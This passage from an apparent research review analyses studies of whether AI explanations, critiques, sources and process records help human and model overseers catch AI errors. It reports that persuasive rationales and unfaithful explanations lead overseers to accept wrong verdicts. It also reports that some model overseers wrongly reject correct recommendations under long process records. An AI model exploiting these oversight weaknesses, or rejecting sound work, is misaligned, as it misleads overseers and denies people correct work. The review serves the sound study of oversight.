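*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on science, long documents, factual claims and deception. Where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from 416 people on 3,957 items, including plans that might be dangerous and conversations in which a model might be lying. It tested two kinds of help. One showed up to three answers from a Claude Sonnet model with reasons, in random order and without marking the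 one the model preferred. The other used a Gemini model to split each task into smaller questions, most of which the model had already answered.

The table applies the formula to each display. A negative number in the fourth column is a loss:

| Display | AI's accuracy | Change when the AI is right | Change when the AI is wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain: evidence | 60.5% | +8.0 | +2.5 | +5.8 |
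| Jain: reasoning and verdict | 60.5% | +14.7 | −16.5 | +2.4 |
| Xu: two answers | 37.7% | +17.4 | +5.3 | +9.9 |
| Shi: three answers | 65.3% | +7.3 | −16.1 | −0.8 |
| Shi: smaller questions | 63.4% | +11.5 | −14.4 | +2.0 |

In three of the five rows, people's accuracy fell by 14 to 17 points on the items the AI got wrong, while their overall accuracy changed by no more than 3 points. People caught far fewer of the AI's errors with these displays, and this is not visible in overall accuracy alone. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided people were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, while those who saw the three answers were right on only 20.6%.

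The two answers in Xu and colleagues' study did not cause this harm. But the questions were so hard that unaided people answered only 28.4% of them correctly, so few of their answers could change from right to wrong. The gain of 5.3 points on the AI's errors wasn't statistically significant, and most of the benefit came from people adopting answers that were already right.

Showing people several answers without saying which one the model preferred didn't make them independent of the model either. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where the model's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right. Among people who chose from the list, only 11% picked the right answer on a set of conversations that tests for lying, and 16% on a set about which of two replies a user preferred. The reasons given for the wrong answer may have been more convincing, or people might have chosen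 the wrong answers anyway.

The most worrying result for safety involved detailed plans for household robots and similar agents. People working without help correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans. That share fell to 81.2% with the three answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

These comparisons are less reliable than DeepMind's. Shi and colleagues have no record of assigning people to conditions at random. On two of the eight datasets, the models they compared people's ratings with could search the web, but the assistants that helped people could not. The drop on items the models got wrong is large and appears with both kinds of help, but some of it could reflect differences between the groups.

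Routing by confidence also worked less well outside fact-checking. In Xu and colleagues' study, it raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of using whichever of the person and the AI was more accurate overall. Always picking whichever of the two was right would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%.

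The confidence of DeepMind's AI rater came from dozens of separate web searches and tracked its accuracy fairly well. But on Xu and colleagues' three deception datasets, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A system that uses such a confidence score to choose which cases people review will leave many of the model's errors unreviewed, and better evidence or explanations can't help with those.

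## Exam answers that readers cannot check: trust with and without explanations

DeepMind's fact-checkers could search the web, so they didn't have to rely on the AI rater's reasoning. Someone overseeing answers in advanced mathematics may have little else to rely on. Palod and colleagues at Arizona State University recreated that situation with problems from JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Their participants were high-school graduates who had studied mathematics, physics and chemistry but mostly couldn't solve the problems.

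Each person saw eight problems with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong, and said whether each answer was correct. Each correct judgment earned 25 cents on top of a base payment of $3. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

- **Answer only:** no explanation.
- **Trace:** the full reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before it answered.
- **Summary:** a short version of the trace by GPT-4o-mini.
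- **Argument in favour:** a case for the answer by DeepSeek-V3.
- **Both sides:** reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong, also by DeepSeek-V3.

These are explanations of answers, while a rationale explains a verdict on an answer. An overseer who reads a rationale can also compare it with the answer, and may have no exact standard for what is right. Still, the argument in favour is much like a rationale written after the verdict, because DeepSeek-V3 was given an answer and told to explain why it was correct, even when it was wrong. The trace is similar to what a judge model writes before its verdict. Half the answers were wrong, so the test is also closer to the doubtful cases that reach a person than to a judge's whole workload. The results should apply best when the overseer can't check the answer independently, and are little help with faults that anyone can check,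 such as a missed word limit.

### How many right and wrong answers people accepted

Palod and colleagues report precision (P), the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall (R), the share of right answers that people accepted. Because there were as many wrong answers as right ones, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is:

W = R × (1 − P) / P

For the trace, R was 76.0% and P was 57.9%, so W = 76.0 × 42.1 / 57.9, or 55%. Another table in the paper gives both acceptance rates directly. The two versions differ slightly, probably because they include slightly different numbers of people:

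| Display | Right accepted, from P and R | Wrong accepted, from P and R | Right accepted, reported | Wrong accepted, reported | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Trace | 76% | 55% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary | 65% | 52% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument in favour | 75% | 58% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Both sides | 68% | 47% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

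The gap is the share of right answers that readers accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted. Someone who accepted answers at random would have a gap of zero.

### Did the traces persuade or inform?

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but the pooled figures don't support this for traces. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who saw the trace accepted right answers 14.6 percentage points more often and wrong answers almost equally often. A purely persuasive trace would have raised acceptance of both. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was about as large with the trace as with arguments for both sides, the display the paper recommends.

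In the paper's table, false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was 47.3% with the answer alone, 41.9% with the trace and 43.9% with the argument in favour. Yet the paper's text states that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust.

The conclusion probably comes from two other comparisons. People who saw the trace accepted more answers overall than people who saw only the answer (64.5% compared with 57.3%). The whole increase came from right answers, so it doesn't show that the trace persuaded people to accept wrong ones. People who saw the trace also accepted more wrong answers than people who saw both sides, but that comparison doesn't show the effect of the trace itself.

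The experiment does not prove that traces inform people. Each percentage in the table rests on about 100 judgments. The trace widened the gap by 14.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +34 if the judgments are treated as independent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since each person contributed several judgments. The paper's significance tests don't resolve this because they compare each display with both sides, and never the trace with the answer only.

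Four of the study's eight problems were the same for everyone, so differences in difficulty couldn't affect the results on those four. But Palod and colleagues publish only results that pool them with the other four, which they drew at random for each person. Some of the trace's advantage could therefore come from easier problems, although random selection should have kept differences in difficulty small.

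The evidence for showing both sides isn't much stronger. In one regression, people were significantly more accurate with both sides than with the answer alone (p = 0.032). A simpler comparison in the same appendix puts the improvement at 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +17.0, which includes zero. The regression's interval also looks too narrow. The estimated odds of a correct judgment with the answer alone were 0.72 times the odds with both sides, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.97. With about 190 yes-or-no judgments in each group, the interval should be roughly 0.5 to 1.1.

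Two breakdowns of the results conflict. In one, the trace seems to have helped the readers who depended on it most. When people said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged the AI's answer correctly 46.7% of the time with the answer only and 58.9% with the trace, the highest figure for any display.

The other breakdown gives Palod and colleagues more reason to worry. People were asked whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The paper's figures imply that those who found the trace helpful accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, while those who didn't accepted about 53% and 22%. So people who found the trace helpful hardly told right answers from wrong ones. However, people gave this rating after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

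### Arguing both sides

In the paper's example, the problem is an integral and the AI's answer is right. The case in favour works through the solution. The case against identifies no actual mistake, but lists mistakes that somebody could have made, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at one step, which would have led to a different option. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell whether that happened.

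The prompt always asked for reasons on both sides, so DeepSeek-V3 had to produce objections to right answers too. People accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as with the answer only, so the objections didn't simply make them more suspicious. They accepted somewhat more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. This may be because objections to a wrong answer sometimes identify the real error, or because the case in favour looks weak beside them.

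In DeepMind's experiment, the debate group also saw a case for each side and did no better than unaided people, though the fact-checkers in that experiment could look things up. Neither experiment gives a developer good evidence that two-sided explanations will help.

### Sources help more than explanations do

A larger experiment found a clearer persuasive effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw answers from an imaginary AI called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

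| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column is the average of the person's accuracy on right and wrong answers. People agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones in the first row because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly.)

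Averaged over the cases with and without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers by about 9 points and with wrong answers by about 7. This is close to the pattern Palod and colleagues described. The difference may come from the tasks. Readers can notice an odd step in a flawed derivation even if they couldn't have written it themselves, but they can't tell a false population figure from a true one by looking at it.

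Showing sources alone raised people's agreement with the AI's right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered their agreement with its wrong answers by 10. Sources helped even though people always saw the AI's answer, whereas in DeepMind's experiment evidence did no harm when people saw it without the verdict. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of the reduction.

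Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link to a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right only 37.0% of the time, though that was higher than the 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. More careful people may click more, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* that even random citations increased people's self-reported trust in an answer. Trust fell when people checked the citations. So a developer who adds citations to a judge's rationales should first make sure that the cited passages exist and support the claims. Otherwise, the citations may only make wrong verdicts more convincing.

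### When an explanation contradicts itself

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment contained a visible contradiction. In one, the AI answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

People agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. People who saw no explanation agreed with wrong answers about 73% of the time, so the contradictions removed the extra agreement that explanations usually bring. But most people still accepted the wrong answer even though its own explanation disproved it.

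These contradictions arose on their own in the explanations for three of Kim and colleagues' questions, and people may have been more doubtful of the wrong answers to those questions anyway. A better experiment would give the same wrong answer with and without a contradiction in the explanation.

If the effect is real, contradictions in a rationale are worth keeping visible, because they can warn an overseer that the verdict may be wrong. One such contradiction appeared when the judge confirmed all 200 database records and then failed the work because of an expert's opinion. A developer who has another model tidy up rationales before people read them could remove the warning and leave the wrong verdict in place.

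### The formats people prefer

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether overseers choose the kind of explanation that works best for them, using 50 people and six ways of laying out GPT-5's reasoning. They started with reasoning that led to correct answers and planted one error in some of it. Participants had to find the error or say there wasn't one.

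| Format | Picked as favourite | Saw an error in correct reasoning | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first, then steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

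The most popular format included a plan, and 10% of people had no preference. People using the format with a plan found little more than half of the errors. They found nearly all of them with plain step-by-step reasoning.

Lim and colleagues put more weight on the false-alarm rates, which are less reliable. Each person judged only one example in each format, and only some of those examples were correct, so the rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent about two and five false alarms. The differences in locating errors are larger, but the formats didn't all contain the same errors. For one set of factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the smaller-questions and template formats.

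People's impressions were of some use. They most often picked the smaller questions as the best format for locating errors, and that format came second in the actual test. But a developer who asks overseers which display they like could easily end up choosing the plan.

### Can readers tell when an explanation is unfaithful?

A reader may find the error in an explanation and still not know whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. In the exam study, people rated the argument in favour as helpful for understanding the model's reasoning in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But DeepSeek-R1 answered the question, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the argument without seeing R1's reasoning, so the argument may not match it. The trace did come from R1, and people may have rated it lower because it was long and messy.

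Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people understand traces. They took the reasoning of two models on simple maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write the next sentence again. If the next sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They then showed 80 people a sentence from the reasoning and four earlier ones, and asked them to pick the only one that had influenced it.

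People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Taking the most popular choice for each question raised this only to 40%. People's accuracy differed greatly between the models, at 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B, so they may have understood something about DeepSeek-R1.

This test is demanding and partly strange. In one question about a runner's sprints, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began a different sentence at the point where it had stated that each sprint was 60 metres. A reader would naturally have picked the sentence that stated the distance. Levy and colleagues measured changes to the next sentence, not to the final answer. Their test therefore shows that people can't predict which sentences shape a model's wording, but not that they misunderstand which facts the answer depends on.

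Explanations can contain information about a model even if people struggle to use it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helped other models predict its decisions in similar cases. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. But some explanations were badly misleading. In one case, a model explained its decision about whether a car should swerve, then contradicted that explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. All the readers in this study were models, so it can't show whether people would benefit as much.

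In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, Aziz (2026) asked eight participants to rate the faithfulness of explanations for 100 hate-speech classifications. Their ratings had almost no correlation (below 0.03) with the thesis's measure of faithfulness. But that measure compared each explanation with the words human annotators had marked as important, so it measured agreement with human reasons rather than faithfulness.

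The thesis also found, without relying on that measure, that average trust was 96% to 98% as high when the classification was wrong as when it was right. The evidence is limited because there were only eight participants, but it fits the other studies in which fluent explanations gave people little warning of a mistake.

### What a second explanation can reveal

An older experiment suggests that readers judge responses better when they can compare them. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) showed 99 people headlines suggested by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with several kinds of explanation, including deliberately false reasons that the researchers had told the model to give. People trusted the responses with false reasons about as much as the rest when they rated each response separately, but ranked them below those with ordinary reasons when they compared responses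 side by side.

Ranking may be more sensitive because it forces people to express small preferences that disappear on a five-point scale. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful, a limitation they acknowledge. People may have marked the false reasons down for being irrelevant or odd, without detecting anything about how the model worked.

In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé asked GPT-4 to explain why a hotel review was genuine, and then why the same review was fake. GPT-4 cited the review's very positive language both times. Each explanation is plausible alone, but a reader who compares them can tell that positive language doesn't explain why the model would choose one verdict over the other.

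Zhao and Daumé turned this into a measure. They calculate how much an explanation shifts the model's own odds towards its verdict:

C = log [p(verdict | review, explanation) / p(opposite | review, explanation)] − log [p(verdict | review) / p(opposite | review)]

If the model gives its verdict odds of 4 to 1 both before and after the explanation, C is zero and the explanation added no support. By this measure, between 62% and 86% of explanations from three small models failed to support their own verdicts. Training the models to write more consistent explanations raised their consistency scores by 43% to 292%, but raised scores on a separate test of faithfulness by only 1.5% to 9.7%. In that test, a second model learned from the explanations and then tried to predict the first model's verdicts. The gain in consistency therefore didn't make the explanations much more informative about the model.

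An overseer can try the hotel-review comparison on a judge model by asking it to justify the opposite verdict. If the judge praises answer A for its clear structure, then praises answer B for the same thing when asked to defend B, clear structure is a poor reason to accept either verdict. The overseer learns less if the judge gives different reasons for each answer, because a judge can invent separate reasons for each side.

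## Studies where explanations helped, or made overseers too suspicious

### Explanations that cover every answer

Some displays let readers compare explanations without having to ask for a second one. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, along with GPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong. Each of four groups saw something different next to the answer:

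| Shown with the model's answer | Followed it when it was right | Chose the correct option when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The students who saw the model's explanations were the only group to score higher than the model would have on its own (60%). Compared with students who saw only the model's answer, they followed more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones, though they left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

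The explanations may have helped because GPT-5 had to write a sentence or two about each option. When it chose the wrong option, readers still had its comments on the right one, and they could check the comments on both against the argument in the question. Its probability estimates were less useful because it often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

The result for errors rests on only four questions. The paper also reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for corrected errors, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. No group answered the questions unaided. Seeing a wrong answer may itself mislead people, and the explanations might only have undone part of that harm.

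Cohen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 100 students on abstract picture puzzles, which require working out the missing panel of a pattern. The model was again right 60% of the time. Unaided students solved 24.6% of the puzzles and students with AI help solved 53.5% to 60.5%, but no kind of help was significantly better than the model's answer alone. When the model was wrong, students who saw its explanation found the correct answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. That difference was not quite statistically significant, and it is hard to interpret because the explanations and the probabilities came from different models and the researchers selected the puzzles separately for each group.

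A smaller experiment with 27 students avoided this problem by showing them the model's answer first and its explanation second. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose after the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written arguments, while readers of a picture puzzle have to translate the words back into shapes. The prompts also differed, because for the puzzles the model had to justify only the option it preferred, which left readers with no competing explanation to compare. Explaining both sides is probably not enough by itself, since two-sided explanations of exam answers and factual claims had mixed results.

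A very small study also found that explanations helped. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Trust*, asked 20 volunteers to predict how much one member of an online community trusted another, based on a network of other members' ratings. Model-written reasoning raised their accuracy by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%. But each volunteer saw every question twice, once with the reasoning and once without, so some may have remembered it. The researchers also hid the model's final answer, so the test differs from a display that shows a verdict. They don't separate results for right and wrong reasoning, so confidence may have risen just as much when the reasoning was wrong.

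### Critiques that point to a fault

A critique claims that a particular part of an answer is wrong, which is a narrower claim than most explanations make. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. OpenAI later extended this to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes lines of code and explains what is wrong with them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained it mostly on code that contractors had inserted subtle bugs into (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

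CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code alone, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. It also reported more trivial problems and more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its critiques produced more comprehensive critiques than unaided contractors did. Their critiques contained fewer false claims than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of unaided contractors. Longer critiques from CriticGPT caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, so McAleese and colleagues could trade one kind of mistake for the other.

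All the code in these tests had a known bug, so the results can't show how often a critique would persuade someone to reject good code. Another check came closer to measuring this. CriticGPT reviewed answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% of "flawless" answers when second raters saw no critique. Some of the difference must come from CriticGPT picking out worse answers, but the critiques may also have led some raters to give a lower score.

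Newer critics show the same trade-off. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 research papers. GPT-5.2's reviews scored higher than the top-rated human review on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, but its individual criticisms were less often correct.

OpenAI decided to accept more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms when it built a code reviewer for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write the value of showing a comment as:

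value = p × saving − checking cost − (1 − p) × false-alarm cost

Here p is the probability that the comment is correct. Suppose a missed bug would take up an hour later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worth showing if p is above 0.21. For a style fault that would take up only 6 minutes later, p must be above 0.94. The best critic therefore depends on who receives its output, and Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from the checks they use in training.

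Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that the comments are often useful, but it doesn't measure how many were correct. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

Asking a model for a critique can also change its verdict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, review short programs, sometimes also asking them for an explanation and a proposed fix. The share of correct programs that the models rejected was 5.4 percentage points higher when they were asked for both. However, some of the programs labeled correct had real defects. With corrected labels, the share rose only from 3.7% to 5.9%.

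Even low rates like these produce a large share of false alarms when most programs are correct. If 10 of 100 programs have bugs, a reviewer that explains its verdicts would reject about 10 buggy programs and 5 correct ones, so a third of its rejections would be wrong. A developer can often identify the false alarms by testing the explanation. In one example, Claude Haiku traced a function for finding common divisors and showed that it would call itself forever with the same two numbers, which anyone can check by running the function on those numbers. When the models rejected a buggy program, their proposed fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time.

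### What experts do with a judge's criticism

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested a judge model's scores and rationales on 12 people with teaching experience, whereas Farrag's experiment had no human readers. The participants scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5, then saw the judge's output and could revise their scores. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points.

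Some of that improvement is doubtful, because the researcher who set the correct scores had read the judge's comments. The gain was 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against scores based only on the experts' first ratings. The study also had no group that rated the videos twice without AI, so a second look alone might have helped. But the judge did find real faults, including one in a video that placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division, which all 12 experts had accepted.

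Dong and colleagues also replaced some of the judge's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the good scores, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But even when the planted score was four points off, the most the scale allows, they objected only 55% of the time. The errors probably did limited damage because the experts had already recorded their own scores. They revised only 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error, compared with 17% after a good score.

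Critiques can also affect where people look. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 professional developers to review programs, sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. When developers started from GPT-4's review, they kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly commented on the lines it pointed to. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but didn't find a greater number of serious ones or save time. A feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed AI critique similarly influences which issues people notice in a research paper. An overseer may therefore judge each criticism well and still miss a worse fault that the critique doesn't mention.

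### Model overseers that rejected correct work

A model that checks another model's work often receives a written record of the steps the other model supposedly took. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how these records affect five language models acting as overseers, and collected 4,551 usable judgments on 19 tasks.

In one task, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The overseer saw four restaurants, seven review excerpts and a recommendation, which it had to accept or reject. The wrong recommendation was too expensive, and one reviewer complained about an $80 meal. The recommendation came with either no process record, a four-step summary, a detailed walk through every requirement, or a longer version with a claim that the price had been double-checked. Chen and colleagues wrote the records from templates, so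 the records did not reflect how any model had actually chosen.

One might expect the longer records to make overseers miss errors. They didn't. The overseers rejected at least 99% of wrong recommendations with every kind of record, and nearly always named the broken requirement. But three of the five rejected many more *correct* recommendations when the record was long. The table shows the share of correct recommendations they rejected, with and without a label on each excerpt saying which restaurant it was about:

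| Overseer | No labels, no record | No labels, longest record | Labels, no record | Labels, longest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less.

To separate an overseer's ability to tell right from wrong from its readiness to accept, Chen and colleagues used signal detection theory. Let H be the share of wrong recommendations the overseer rejects and F the share of right ones it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

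ability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

readiness to accept: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Suppose one overseer rejects 84% of wrong recommendations and 16% of right ones, which gives a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. Another rejects 98% of wrong recommendations and 50% of right ones. The second overseer's d′ is also about 2, but the c is about −1, so this overseer needs less evidence to reject a recommendation. If half the recommendations are wrong, the first overseer is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. Judged by accuracy alone, the second would seem worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, although the two differ only in how suspicious they are.

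Chen and colleagues conclude that the longer records changed only the overseers' suspicion (c). The overseers clearly became more suspicious, but the claim that their ability (d′) stayed the same depends on very few judgments. Without labels, the detailed record lowered the share of missed errors from 1.4% to zero, a difference of about four judgments out of 285. When overseers catch nearly everything, a change that small has a large effect on d′. If they had still missed those four errors, d′ would have fallen.

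The labels removed a large part of the suspicion. Without them, overseers couldn't tell which restaurant a complaint was about, and they gave this as the reason for about 60% of their mistaken rejections. Rejecting was arguably sensible, since they had been told to verify claims against the evidence. With labels, they never gave this reason.

But mistaken rejections fell by less than one would expect. Without labels there were 592, about 355 of them because of the missing link. Removing those would have left about 237, but there were 342 with labels. Rejections because no review positively confirmed a requirement rose from about 65 to about 165. Some overseers apparently had more than one objection and reported only the first, or found a new objection when the old one no longer applied. So fixing the problem an overseer gives as its reason may not change its verdict.

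In the worst case, confidence was little help in spotting these mistakes. Qwen3-Next-80B's self-reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

This experiment had no human overseers, so it doesn't show how people behave. It also doesn't show what happens when the error is hidden, because the evidence against every wrong recommendation was visible.

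People can also become too suspicious, though the evidence comes from kinds of help other than explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which 400 people worked on LSAT questions and a number-estimation task with one of three interventions, such as a permanent warning or highlighting of uncertain words. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally didn't help people rely on the AI more appropriately. Suspicion isn't always harmful to accuracy, though. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with negative attitudes to AI wrongly changed more of its correct labels, but they were still more accurate overall because they missed fewer incorrect ones.

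### Why the results differ

**How often the model is right** explains little. It was right about 60% of the time in both of Cohen and colleagues' larger experiments and on the doubtful sentences that DeepMind's fact-checkers saw. Yet explanations helped LSAT readers correct errors and did nothing clear for puzzle solvers, while fact-checkers who saw reasoning and a verdict caught fewer errors than those with no help. In the net-effect formula, accuracy only weights the gains and losses and doesn't explain their size. (The LSAT study compared explanations with a bare answer instead of no help, so the baselines differ.)

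**The reader's skill** matters, perhaps because skilled readers know things the model doesn't rather than because they judge explanations better. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and a model together had beaten either alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were right less often. People could have succeeded simply by answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. That strategy beats the model alone only when people know things the model doesn't. When Recchia and colleagues used questions outside most people's knowledge, the help they tested gave no overall advantage. In their second experiment, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

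**Pointing at something visible** isn't enough to make an explanation useful. The puzzle explanations described shapes the reader could already see. A used-car buyer can see a dent in a photograph, but not how much it should lower the price. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people rejected wrong price advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

The results fit better with the idea that explanations help when **the reader can check the stated reason**, as long as checking is easy and settles the question. LSAT readers had the whole argument on the page, and a programmer can run the input that supposedly breaks a function. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), which includes experiments with people, found that judging a critique is easier than writing one. DeepMind's fact-checkers could also check the AI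 rater's reasoning, but they had to read sources and search the web to do it, and many may not have bothered once they had a convincing answer.

People also have to want to check the AI's claims. In the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, participants tended to trust the AI less if they used the underlying evidence and more if they used its explanations. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." If distrust is what leads people to check, making a reason easy to check will mostly help those who already doubted the AI.

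These experiments differ in too many ways to settle whether explanations help or mislead overseers. A better test would use one set of LSAT questions and vary only the explanation. The explanation would cover either the chosen option or every option, and would either quote the words it relies on or leave readers to find them. The test would also need a group that gets no help, and many more than four wrong answers.
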